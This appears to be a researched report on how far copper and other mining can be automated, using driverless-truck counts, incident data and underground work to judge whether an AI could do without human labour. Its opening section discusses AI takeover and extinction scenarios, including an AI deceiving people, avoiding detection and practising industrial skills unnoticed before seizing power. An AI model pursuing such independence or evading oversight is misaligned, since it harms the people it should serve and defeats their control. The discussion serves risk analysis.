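# How far mining can be automated, and whether it limits an AI's independence from human labour

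## Why raw materials matter to an AI's independence

All computing hardware depends on mined metals and minerals. A data centre contains copper in its cables and transformers, steel and aluminium in its racks, and silicon, gold, tin and tantalum in its chips and circuit boards. The power stations and transmission lines that supply it contain much more metal. All of this equipment wears out, and producing replacements takes human labour. If people stopped working, could AI systems obtain the materials to repair their hardware, and then to build more?

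The question comes up mostly in arguments about whether an AI could get rid of humanity and survive. Some writers treat dependence on human labour as a safeguard, since a hostile AI would still need miners, electricians and chip engineers. Others agree that AI depends on human labour for now but expect that to end.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a definition of AI independence. She calls AI systems and the machines that sustain them self-sufficient if, after every human died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The machines include chips, power plants, the industry behind both, and robots able to build and maintain it all. An AI that knew how to run a copper mine would not meet the definition if the mine had no robots for it to operate, although Cotra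 allows that it might find some creative way round the shortage.

AIs would need the least from mines if they only had to keep running. Robots would have to repair and eventually replace generators, cooling equipment and buildings, which takes metal, though existing stocks could supply it for a while. Making more copies might take no metal at first, because, as Cotra suggests, AIs could distil themselves into smaller models and fit more of them on the same chips. After that they would need more hardware, and Cotra describes a process that starts with robots mining high-purity quartz for silicon wafers. (Manufacturers mostly use the purest quartz for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, and make the silicon itself from more ordinary quartz, so a chip industry needs both.) If the AIs then grew by many orders of magnitude, they would exhaust the convenient deposits and have to find new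 ones or substitutes.

Mining limits an AI only for as long as the AI runs on something like present-day chips, motors and power lines, and that hardware might change beyond recognition. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra imagines microscopic machines, something like bacteria, that copy themselves within hours out of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would have little need for copper mines. Cotra thinks they might arrive before a robot-run industry does, while Lee thinks they could plausibly take decades to develop.

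Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no test, but Cotra has also set out a graded scale for any one sector of the economy in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It is based on how far the sector's output would fall if all the people in it vanished. She writes that in every major sector the fall would be 100%, and always would have been. She names three thresholds that machines might cross. The table applies them to an imaginary copper mine that produces 100,000 tonnes a year with people and AI-run machines working together.

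| Threshold | Cotra's test | Output without the people | Output without the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Removing people stops everything | 0 | 60,000 t |
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | 500 t | 50,000 t |
| Parity | Losing the AIs hurts more than losing the people | 40,000 t | 30,000 t |
| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output | 105,000 t | 5,000 t |

The output lost by removing people and the output lost by removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In Cotra's farming example, losing the machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and losing the people would cut them by 100%.

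Applying the scale to a real mine requires choosing a time period. Driverless trucks can keep running for a while after the last person leaves, so the loss might be close to zero over an hour but total over a year. Another useful measure is unattended running time, which is how long a machine or site keeps producing before it needs human intervention. The scale also needs a boundary, because a mine could pass the adequacy test while still relying on people elsewhere to make its tyres, explosives and replacement motors. It would then stop soon after those people stopped working. Self-sufficient AI requires something like adequacy in all the linked sectors at once, with enough output left after repairs to build additional machines.

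### Would killing everyone be suicide?

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger argued on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably destroy itself as well. He was answering the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger argues that even if this happened, the AI would lose the people who maintain the systems it needs. People run the grid that powers data centres and make replacements for the parts that break. The graphics processors that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and new ones come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the knowledge in that supply chain is unwritten, and engineers learn it through apprenticeship.

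His examples are electricity and chips. Both depend on mining, but the effects of losing it would come later, since a grid can run on the copper already in it long after the last copper mine closes.

Heninger accepts that a clever enough AI might work out how to do everything itself, but says it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. Better robots would reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have good hands and still find particular trades hard to learn. A prudent AI would therefore practise first, and people would be likely to notice. It is much easier to find out whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than whether it is deceiving its makers about its goals. An unexplained mine ought to be easier still to spot, because of the large hole and the heavy traffic in and out.

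But an AI could practise running a mine without appearing to rebel, by running one for a mining company with everybody's approval. Cotra expects AI companies, chip makers and equipment suppliers to race to automate their own operations as soon as AI can handle them, because the work will go faster and cost less. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also warns policymakers that a single software update might be enough to put hostile AI in control of millions of robots in ordinary use. Heninger's warning sign would still apply to jobs that no company had found worth automating, because an AI would have to practise those for its own purposes.

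Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the post is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), disputed its premise. One argued that a system able to kill everyone in an instant is by assumption extremely capable, so it would already have secured its independence, or would at least foresee such an obvious mistake. Another suggested that it might have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repair and expansion. A comment under the AI Impacts version complains that Heninger overstates the problems by never trying to solve them from the AI's side. This complaint has some merit, because an AI would not need a working mine on the first day, only good reason to expect one before its stocks ran out.

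None of this quite refutes him, since his claim is about an AI that starts from roughly the present economy, and the first objector concedes that an AI would have to become independent before killing humans. Another LessWrong post, *The AI apocalypse myth*, led to the same exchange. It describes exterminating humans as "mass suicide" for AIs. According to the reply, this is probably true today, but if AI-controllable systems keep improving, they will eventually be able to maintain and extend the mines, factories and power networks they depend on. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the work machines can do, and by when.

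According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI remains vulnerable as long as it cannot replace all humans, because it needs a constant supply of electricity and humans do not.

Heninger's argument also assumes an AI that cares about its own future. He argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, but admits that murder-suicide happens among humans. Dependence on human labour gives people no protection from an AI that misjudges how dependent it is. A LessWrong reader described this more mundane case, in which a fairly limited system seizes computers, communications and power without thinking it through, does enormous damage, and later finds nobody left to maintain it.

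RAND came to a similar requirement by a different route. Its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and worked through nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found that an AI would need four things to create a true extinction threat:

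- the objective of causing human extinction;
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, that is, computers that control physical equipment;
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed and worked on the study, wrote in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. The pathogen scenario shows why the list includes maintainers. Some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to go after them, but by then, according to the report, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly have shut down.

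This is a lower bar than Cotra's. An AI that only had to outlast a scattered remnant of humanity for a few years might manage on stored parts and fuel, without opening a mine. It would need newly mined material to survive long term, and especially to grow.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, objects that RAND measured the wrong thing. Its paper *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that those who take power seldom do so by killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over anything further. Cotra likewise thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks, presumably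 including mining. Mining automation therefore matters much more to whether an AI could do without people than to whether it could rule them.

### From rock to metal

Copper mining is a convenient example of the physical work involved, because power lines, motors and chips all use copper, and a copper mine includes most of the stages that other metals require.

Mining begins with exploration. Geologists map the surface, measure the magnetic and electrical properties of the ground, and drill out narrow cylinders of rock for a laboratory to analyse. The results give the ore grade (the share of the wanted metal in the rock by weight) and a three-dimensional model of where the richer rock lies. Most prospects never become mines. Those that do commonly take more than a decade, part of which is spent building roads, power lines and water supply and stripping away the barren rock on top.

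Production in an open pit follows a cycle. A rig drills a pattern of holes into a step of rock about 10 to 15 metres high. A crew fills the holes with explosive, usually based on ammonium nitrate, connects the detonators, clears the area, fires the blast and checks for charges that failed to explode. Shovels load the broken rock into trucks, the largest of which carry more than 300 tonnes, and the trucks haul ore to the crusher and waste to a dump. Underground mining follows much the same cycle in less space, with the added work of supporting the roof and ventilating the tunnels.

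The ore next goes to the concentrator, a plant that separates the valuable mineral from waste rock. Crushers reduce boulders to pieces the size of a fist or smaller. Rotating mills, partly filled with steel balls, grind those into a wet powder. Operators then add chemicals that make the copper minerals repel water, so the grains cling to air bubbles and rise as a froth, which the plant skims off. The froth dries into a concentrate that is perhaps a quarter to a third copper. The leftover material, called tailings, flows to a dam that needs monitoring long after the mine has closed.

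Copper mining needs heavy machinery because it moves so much rock. If the ore is 0.6% copper and the concentrator recovers 90% of that copper, one tonne of metal takes 1 ÷ (0.006 × 0.9), or about 185 tonnes of ore. If the pit also yields two tonnes of waste for each tonne of ore, the trucks move about 555 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper.

Smelting turns concentrate into metal. A furnace at around 1,200°C drives off sulphur and separates iron and other impurities as slag, and further treatment leaves copper that is about 99% pure. To refine it, workers cast the copper into plates and hang them in an acid bath, where an electric current moves the copper to a second set of plates, at about 99.99% purity. Some ores allow a shorter process, in which acid dissolves the copper directly from heaped rock. Silicon for chips is made from quartz in an electric furnace, then chemically purified to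 a far stricter standard than copper needs.

All of these stages need maintenance. Rock wears down shovel teeth, crusher linings and the insides of the mills, and slurry erodes pumps and pipes. Conveyor belts tear, hoses burst, tyres fail and dust blinds sensors. Mechanics do much of the repair work in awkward places, on parts that may weigh several tonnes, and they may have to improvise when a fault is new to them. The mine also consumes diesel or electricity, explosives, steel balls and chemicals, all of which somebody has to make and deliver.

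The stages run in sequence, so a stoppage at any one of them eventually stops the supply of metal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chain has ten stages and each has a 99% chance of running for a day without human help. The whole chain then has about a 90% chance of running for a day (0.99¹⁰) and about a 5% chance of running for thirty days (0.99³⁰⁰). If each stage's daily chance were 99.99%, the thirty-day figure would be 97%. Small gaps in reliability therefore add up quickly over a long chain, although stockpiles between stages would reduce the effect, and failures that hit several stages at once, such as a power cut, would also change the figures.

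### Three meanings of "automated"

A company that reports an automated mine may mean any of three things, and only one of them amounts to independence.

Automation in mining may mean fewer workers per tonne. That ratio can fall for a very long time without reaching zero, and bigger trucks lower it with no computer involved. A lower ratio also doesn't have to mean fewer workers, since a mine that doubles its output per worker and triples its output employs half as many people again. Lee expects much of the economy to go this way. In Cotra and Lee, he describes companies automating 95% to 99% of a job, hiring a person for the remainder, and then expanding the operation.

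An automated mine may have no workers on site, or more often none in the pit. The usual method is remote operation, in which a person controls or supervises a machine from a distance, sometimes from a city hundreds of kilometres away. This can make mining much safer for people who would otherwise work near blasting. But the site has fewer workers only because the labour has moved elsewhere. Without the people in the control room, the machines would run only for as long as they can operate unattended.

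Automated mining may also mean no workers at all, whether in the pit, the workshop, the control room or the factories that supply the spare parts. A self-sufficient AI would need this level of automation. The obstacle is residual labour, the human work a mine still needs once its other tasks are automated. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots may do 99% of the work, but someone has to be on site for the 1% they cannot do. The same applies to logging and to work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces all over the world.

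Cotra and Lee disagree about whether anyone will pay to remove that last 1%, and this has a lot to do with the gap between their forecasts (she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while his median is fifty). Their interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that many suppliers far upstream of the chip factories have less incentive to automate. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots, which could do many different manual tasks, would take over the leftover jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. Lee thinks it will stay cheaper to pair a specialised machine with a person who carries the parts over and repairs it when it breaks. A mining company can keep that arrangement indefinitely because a few mechanics cost it little, but an AI with no people to call on would have to replace them whatever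 the cost.

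## Deployed machines at surface mines

Surface mines are the best place to see how big that remainder is, because companies have run driverless trucks in them commercially since 2008. An autonomous haulage system (the trucks and the positioning equipment, radio network and dispatch software that run them) takes the driver out of the cab. A person typically still operates the shovel that fills the truck, and other people build the roads, load explosives and repair the machines.

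### How a driverless truck completes a cycle

The system needs a map before any truck can move. Surveyors measure the roads, junctions, loading areas and dumps, and a control-room worker called the builder turns the measurements into a virtual mine with lanes, speed limits and turning loops. Every blast changes the shape of the pit, so the builder has to keep updating the map.

Each truck finds its place on the map by satellite. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is too much for a vehicle that may be nine metres wide. A fixed station at a precisely surveyed point on the site broadcasts corrections that cut the error to centimetres. Motion sensors on the truck track its position during short gaps in the signal.

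The dispatch software then picks a shovel for the truck to visit. In *考虑动态需求的露天矿山无人驾驶矿卡实时调度方法*, a paper on real-time dispatch, 韩, 李 and colleagues (2026) write that most existing methods estimate how long a truck would wait at each loading or dumping point and count only the trucks already heading there.

Once the truck has a destination, the control system reserves the next stretch of road for it alone and extends the reservation as the truck advances. Miners call this stretch the permission line, and people driving water carts, graders and pickups in the same area can see it on a screen. Their vehicles broadcast their positions, and the system draws a protective boundary around each one. A truck brakes if one of those boundaries touches its lane.

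At the loading area, the shovel operator marks where the truck should stop. The truck usually drives round a loop and reverses under the shovel's bucket, and the operator fills it in a few passes and releases it. On the road, laser and radar sensors scan for anything that isn't on the map, such as a fallen rock. At the dump, the truck reverses to an assigned point and raises its tray. If it fails to tip at a crusher, a controller can remotely order it to tip after checking the crusher's signal light.

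All this depends on the virtual mine matching the real one. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the regulator WorkSafe Western Australia, describes a night-shift collision that happened after a controller sent a truck round a loop to reach an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground, and the driver of an oncoming water cart did not know where the truck was going. The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time.

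Some newer systems control more of the driving from on board the truck. 张 (Zhang), of the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes one from the supplier Eacon in which each truck mostly drives itself and a remote server coordinates the fleet. Eacon's system also lets driverless and manned trucks share roads, shovels and dumps.

### When a truck stops itself

A truck may stop because it has lost its position or its radio link, detected an object, slid out of its lane, met a manned vehicle or developed a fault. In "exception" mode it applies all its brakes. Sometimes the cause goes away and the truck carries on by itself. If the sensors have picked up an object, a person has to check it and clear it. If the truck cannot continue, a worker drives out, climbs into the cab, switches to manual control and moves it.

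Recovering a truck can be dangerous. In December 2019, two trucks at a Western Australian pit lost communication, and two workers went to relocate them. The boundaries around the workers' vehicles kept the trucks in exception mode. When the workers switched those vehicles off, the boundaries disappeared and the trucks set off again, just as one worker was entering a cab and the other was about to board. One braked from inside and the other stepped out of the way. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for the Australian coal industry, points out that every system had functioned as designed.

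A similar thing happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, according to Mining Monthly. A truck lost its connection while in position to load, so the excavator operator grounded the bucket and left the cab. The connection returned, and the truck reversed into the excavator.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that the Western Australian regulator published for January 2010 to May 2021. In the largest group, 18 incidents, a manned vehicle crossed a driverless truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten more, trucks lost their grip on wet roads, sometimes because a water truck had sprayed too much. Controllers cannot directly see how slippery a road is, so they rely on people in the pit to report it. The summaries cover only incidents that mines reported and omit driving hours, so they cannot be used to calculate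 an accident rate.

A mine with no people would avoid the largest group of incidents, because it would have no manned vehicles to hit. It could also drop the screens, the protective boundaries and most of the rules for sharing a road, which would make driving easier. But recovery would be harder, because a truck that skidded across a ramp would stay there until another machine moved it, and one blocked ramp can hold up a whole fleet.

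### Drills, explosives, shovels, bulldozers and trains

An autonomous drill rig works from a list of hole positions and depths. It drives to the first position, levels itself on jacks, drills to the set depth, raises the drill string and moves on. *河南省金属非金属露天矿山智能化应用场景汇编* (2026), a catalogue of automation at open-pit mines in the Chinese province of Henan, also lists automatic changing of the drill rods. Collisions are less serious than with trucks because rigs move slowly and seldom meet traffic, but they do happen. In one case in Western Australia, a rig crossed a line of cones into a zone where people were drilling because someone had entered the wrong boundary for its working area. It stopped about 15 metres from a manned rig after workers called the control room.

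Explosive charging is mechanised more than automated. The Henan catalogue describes a truck that mixes an emulsion explosive and fills the holes mechanically, which lightens the crew's work. People generally still do the rest of the blasting work.

Loading has also been harder to automate than hauling, because each bucketful changes the rock face, so the next one needs a different movement. The approach in the Henan catalogue is to convert excavators to remote control and use them to load driverless trucks.

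Bulldozer automation is more advanced. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous system at Australian coal mines, where bulldozers push broken rock off the coal in long parallel slots. The operator assigns a bulldozer to a slot and makes the first push by remote control. The machine then repeats the push by itself until it finishes the job or has made 12 passes, at which point the operator has to reconnect.

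Ore trains have an easier task than any of these because rails guide them. Rio Tinto's AutoHaul system has run driverless trains since 2018 in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia. Each train is more than two kilometres long and carries roughly 28,000 tonnes of ore from mine to port. The signalling system assigns it a length of clear track, and an on-board computer controls the throttle and brakes to keep it within that length and the speed limit. Controllers monitor the trains from Perth, more than 1,000 km away. Crews still inspect and repair the track, wagons and locomotives.

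### How many driverless trucks there are

GlobalData, a market-research company, publishes the most widely quoted count. The table combines its figures with an earlier figure for 2022 from Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Date | World | China | Australia | World outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | – | 706 | – |
| November 2023 | 1,704 | – | – | – |
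| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | 1,518 |
| November 2024 | 2,348 | – | 942 | – |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | – | 1,841 |

*MINE* magazine published the two November figures, and *Mining Technology* published the country figures for July 2024 and July 2025. The latest figures come from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

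Nearly all the recent growth has been in China, which accounted for 87% of the trucks added in the year to July 2025 and 95% of those added in the year after. The fleet outside China grew by 15% in the first year and 6% in the second, although the industry there had used the technology for longer. Any acceleration in the world total therefore mostly reflects automation in China, largely at its coal mines.

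In July 2024, the American firm Caterpillar and Japan's Komatsu had built 74% of the autonomous mining trucks whose brand was known, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024). Two years later, the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG had overtaken both.

China Energy had the most trucks of any owner in July 2025, with 509, followed by Guanghui Energy with 420, BHP with 360 and Rio Tinto with 305. All of Guanghui's trucks worked at a single coal mine, Baishihu. Guanghui has since moved into first place. Fortescue, another Pilbara iron-ore company, had 190, according to AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) reports that ten mines hold 30% of the world's autonomous and remotely operated trucks, drills and loaders.

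Published counts differ for several reasons. GlobalData includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which carry the equipment but may still have a driver, and its public summaries do not list them separately. Suppliers tend to report every truck they have ever delivered, a total that may not match the number at work. Komatsu, for example, announced in April 2026 that it had commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck, a model in the largest size class that carries 290 tonnes (Mining Connection, *Komatsu Commissions Its 1,000th Ultra-class Autonomous Haul Truck*, 2026). The Chinese supplier CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August 2026, according to Gonzalez (*CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, 2026).

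Adding up suppliers' figures would also count some trucks twice, since one company may build the truck and another supply the driving system. Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, reports more than 1,500 installations of Eacon's system on battery-electric trucks, and a truck maker could include the same vehicles in its own total.

GlobalData may be missing trucks in China. China Energy News (中国能源报, 2026) reports more than 4,000 in operation there at the end of 2025, based on statistics it calls incomplete. That is more than GlobalData found seven months later. The count is roughly consistent with Eacon's own figures, reported by Zhang, of over 2,300 trucks in operation by December 2025 and more than half of the Chinese market.

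Some published fleet counts are out of date. In a 2026 roundup for the trade publication Skillings, Pitts says, based on a company profile, that Rio Tinto has "more than 130" driverless trucks, but GlobalData had counted 305 a year earlier.

The driverless share of all mine trucks also depends on the total number of trucks, which is uncertain too. GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* puts the world's surface mining fleet, excluding quarries, at 240,313 machines at the end of 2025, 62% of them trucks. The 5,684 driverless trucks would then be 3.8% of about 149,000. The previous edition put the fleet at only 173,885 machines at the end of 2024, including about 106,000 trucks, which would make the share 5.4%.

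GlobalData's count of the world's mining fleet rose 38% in a year, but the fleet itself did not grow that much. Almost the whole increase is in the Asia-Pacific region, so GlobalData probably found Chinese machines it had previously missed. These figures support only a rough estimate of the share, about 4 to 5%. Trucks that carry less than 50 tonnes make up 36% of the larger count, and excluding them all would raise the share to about 6% at most. GlobalData's head of mining research told Robarts that well over 10% of haul trucks in Australia are autonomous or autonomous-ready.

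The share of rock moved could be quite different, because one 290-tonne truck carries as much as three of the 90-tonne trucks common in newer Chinese fleets. Autonomous haulage systems work at industrial scale. Komatsu's customers have moved 11.5 billion tonnes with its system since 2008. Most of that was not from copper mines, and much of it was iron ore. At the ratio for the example mine in the first section, 555 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper, the same tonnage would yield about 21 million tonnes of copper, close to what the world's copper mines produce in a year. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) gives a company figure of more than 500 million tonnes for 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill, another Pilbara iron-ore mine.

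### Measured effects

Nearly all the productivity figures come from companies that sell or use the machines. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2018 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, at about 15% lower cost. The extra hours, equal to about 8% of the year, come from not stopping for meal breaks or shift changes. Mining companies typically cite productivity gains of 10% to 30%, according to Robarts. At Yimin, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia with 100 driverless electric trucks, the chairman of the operating company told 环球网 (Huanqiu) that each truck performs at 120% of the level of a manned one.

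The figures for other machines are similar. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a presentation from the Robinson copper mine in Nevada that reported a 37% rise in drilling rate. They also cite a trade article that reported 25% higher utilisation for semi-autonomous bulldozers at Lake Vermont, a coal mine in Queensland.

These figures mostly come from comparing a mine before and after automation, or one fleet with another. Mines often improve their roads, radio networks and scheduling when they automate, and some of the gain may come from those changes. Companies with disappointing results also have little reason to publish them. Automation probably does bring gains, since companies keep buying the trucks, but the reported gains could well be too large. A 15% cut in haulage costs is also useful to a mining company, but it is almost no evidence about whether the mine could run without its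 staff.

The most detailed safety study covers BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia, which changed from manned to driverless trucks between the 2014 and 2018 financial years. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, sorted 998 truck incidents from the mine's records. The site-wide incident rate fell by 91%, from 589 to 51 per million driving hours.

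The study also gives separate averages for the two kinds of truck, and the difference is small, with 968 incidents per million hours for manned trucks and 866 for driverless ones. Both averages are higher than the site's highest annual rate, 858, which is impossible if the averages and the annual rates count the same incidents and hours. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the 91% figure is not safe to quote as the effect of removing drivers.

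The manned total also includes 136 injuries to drivers, such as bad backs from rough roads. Without those, manned trucks would have had about 735 incidents per million hours, fewer than the driverless trucks. Preventing such injuries is a large part of the benefit for a mining company. An AI with no drivers to protect would care more about how often its trucks crashed or got stuck, and the Jimblebar data don't show that the driverless trucks did better on that measure.

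The most common hazard was inattentive drivers for manned trucks and road conditions for driverless ones. The mine's staff had filed many of the driverless incidents as financial losses, so a search of the safety records alone would have missed them. Rio Tinto reports roughly a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its manned ones.

### What people still do around the machines

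The number of machines per supervisor varies with the kind of machine.

| Machine | Machines per person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks | About 25 per controller, with one builder | A controller, in Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| Drill rigs | 3 at one workstation design | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |
| Drill rigs | Up to 8, planned from one console | Rio Tinto, in Pitts |
| Bulldozers | Up to 4 | Burgess-Limerick and colleagues |

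If a controller and a builder replace 25 drivers, the labour of driving and directing the trucks falls by 92%. But the controller who gave the figure of 25 called the supervision relentless, and a researcher who visited several control rooms saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. Some of the load comes from reports that the software could have filled in, and the rest from radio calls, network failures, slides, breakdowns and constant changes to the map. Controllers would not be this busy if the system could safely run alone for long.

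Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about what was left for people to do. They mentioned building the virtual mine, clearing detected objects, calling trucks in to load, and improvising fixes for situations the designers had not foreseen. People do most of these jobs at a screen. A capable AI with access to the control system might well take over those jobs without new machinery.

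The work in the pit is a harder problem for it. People still:

- operate the shovels, on board or remotely;
- place detonators and check for misfires;
- grade and water the roads and clear spilled rock;
- recover trucks that have stopped;
- refuel, inspect and repair the machines.

Some of this is changing. Komatsu now offers driverless water trucks, for example, and other companies are testing robots for refuelling and changing tyres.

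Published studies seldom measure how long the machines run unattended, but some limits follow from how the machines work. The semi-autonomous bulldozer needs its operator after 12 passes at most. Drill rigs at Anglo American's Los Bronces copper mine in Chile keep drilling through lunch breaks and shift changes. If the operator of a manned shovel left, the trucks that depend on it would all be queuing beside it within one haul cycle, perhaps half an hour. If an AI worked the shovel by remote control, a diesel fleet would probably run until it needed fuel, which lasts a large truck about a day. A breakdown that blocked the other trucks might stop the fleet sooner if it wasn't cleared.

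### Why haulage came first

Hauling rock suits automation unusually well. A truck drives the same few kilometres over and over, with a load that needs no careful handling, on private land where the company controls access. The savings are large, because a truck that works round the clock would otherwise need four or five drivers to cover its shifts.

The company can also rebuild the site to suit the trucks. Freeport-McMoRan began converting its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona in 2023 and had all 33 driverless trucks running by August 2025. According to Pitts, it built a new command centre, upgraded its data networks, widened roads and set up a zone to keep driverless and manned vehicles apart. Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues drew on 51 sources for *Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (2026) and concluded that planners should let driverless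 haulage influence pit shape, road design, truck choice and the production schedule. The right road width is still an open question that each site has to settle for itself.

Some of the remaining obstacles to driverless haulage are commercial. Krishnan, also in Skillings, describes a mine where Komatsu's system runs the Komatsu trucks, but the Caterpillar trucks still have drivers because they are not configured for that system. Mine operators also hesitate over the capital cost. An AI trying to do without people would have less reason to care about either obstacle, so the 4 to 5% share understates how much of the world's haulage current technology could automate.

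The growth in truck numbers is much weaker evidence about other tasks. It shows how fast companies can copy a working system from one large pit to another. Repair work has few of the features that made haulage easy to automate. A mechanic cannot make more room inside an engine, for example. Extrapolating from the truck count to a date for the fully automated mine would assume that the remaining jobs resemble haulage, which companies chose to automate first.

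Engineers can sometimes redesign a machine to make a difficult job easy. The trucks at Yimin have no cab and run on batteries, and an automated station swaps their batteries in less than six minutes. This avoids the need for a robot that can handle a diesel hose. If designers did the same for filters, tyres and hydraulic lines, maintenance might be automated faster than the difficulty of a mechanic's job now suggests. But they would have to do it for every part that wears out, including those in the battery-swapping station.

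## Underground mines and processing plants

Some of the metal in computing hardware comes from deposits too deep for an open pit, and nearly all the metal passes through a processing plant. Underground mines were slow to adopt driverless machines, which still depend heavily on remote operators. Processing plants have had automatic control for decades. A few people at screens can run a plant, but many more have to be on the plant floor to clean, unblock and rebuild it.

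### Why underground work is harder

Satellite signals don't penetrate rock, so an underground machine typically scans the tunnel walls with a laser and matches their outline to a stored map. Between matches it estimates its movement from wheel turns and motion sensors. Matching is harder where long stretches of tunnel look alike, and dust on the scanner can stop the machine. Every working tunnel also needs its own radio access points and cables, which blasting can damage.

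The map goes out of date as miners extend the tunnels. They drill and blast much as they would in an open pit, but have to wait for fans to clear the gas. Then they remove the rock, lever down loose slabs and drill steel bolts into the roof, often adding mesh and sprayed concrete. Finally they extend the pipes, cables and ventilation ducts. Each round of this work extends the tunnel by only a few metres. The plan for Syama, a gold mine in Mali, called for 96 km of tunnels and shafts to extract 35 million tonnes of ore, or 2.7 metres per thousand tonnes, according to Resolute Mining's *Syama All-In Sustaining Cost reduced to US$746 per ounce* (2018). Automated loaders and trucks mostly work in tunnels that people have already finished.

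Bolts and concrete do not always hold. In July 2025, a magnitude 4.2 seismic event collapsed a tunnel 900 metres down at El Teniente, a Chilean copper mine, and killed six people. Two months later, 800,000 tonnes of wet material rushed through several levels of the Grasberg mine in Indonesia and killed seven. *Scaling Automation Without the Big-Bang* (Wimal, 2026), a talk for the equipment maker Sandvik, cites both disasters as reasons to keep people out of mines. Taking people out protects them but does not make the rock more stable. Grasberg's loaders were already automated, and the talk still gives a forecast of 35% less output from the mine in 2026.

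An underground mine with no people in it would not need breathable air everywhere, and roofs could be left to fall in disused tunnels. But diesel engines need oxygen too, methane in a coal mine can still explode, and hot rock can overheat electronics. Groundwater also keeps seeping in, so an idle mine can be seriously damaged if the pumps stop and the lowest levels flood.

### Automated loaders

The most widely automated underground machine is the load-haul-dump vehicle, or loader, a low machine with a large bucket at the front. It scoops up broken ore, carries it along a tunnel and tips it into a crusher or an ore pass (a shaft down which rock falls to a lower level). More than 50 mines have installed semi-automated loaders since 2006, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. A person in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, then switches the loader to automatic, and it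 drives to the dumping point, tips its load and returns.

At Northparkes, an Australian copper and gold mine, one operator could run four loaders this way, but the crews settled on three because running four was too tiring. The mine first had to solve several practical problems. Dust built up on the cameras and scanners until the automation failed, so the crews devised a way to dump water on them while the designers were still working on a cleaning system. Wheels spun and wore out during digging because a remote operator could not feel them slip, so the designers added a sensor and a coloured warning on the screen.

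Operators digging with remote-controlled loaders collect less rock per bucket than drivers on board. They may also drive too fast over rough ground because they cannot feel it, which adds to repairs. Output still tends to rise because the loaders work more hours. But some mines needed several attempts to make the system work, and some gave up.

### Coal faces with fewer workers

A longwall coal face is closer to a factory line. A cutting machine called a shearer travels back and forth along a wall of coal, often 200 to 400 metres long, and drops the coal onto a conveyor. A row of hydraulic supports holds up the roof and moves forward after each cut, and the roof behind it collapses. Because the machinery moves in a fixed sequence, software can steer the shearer and advance the supports.

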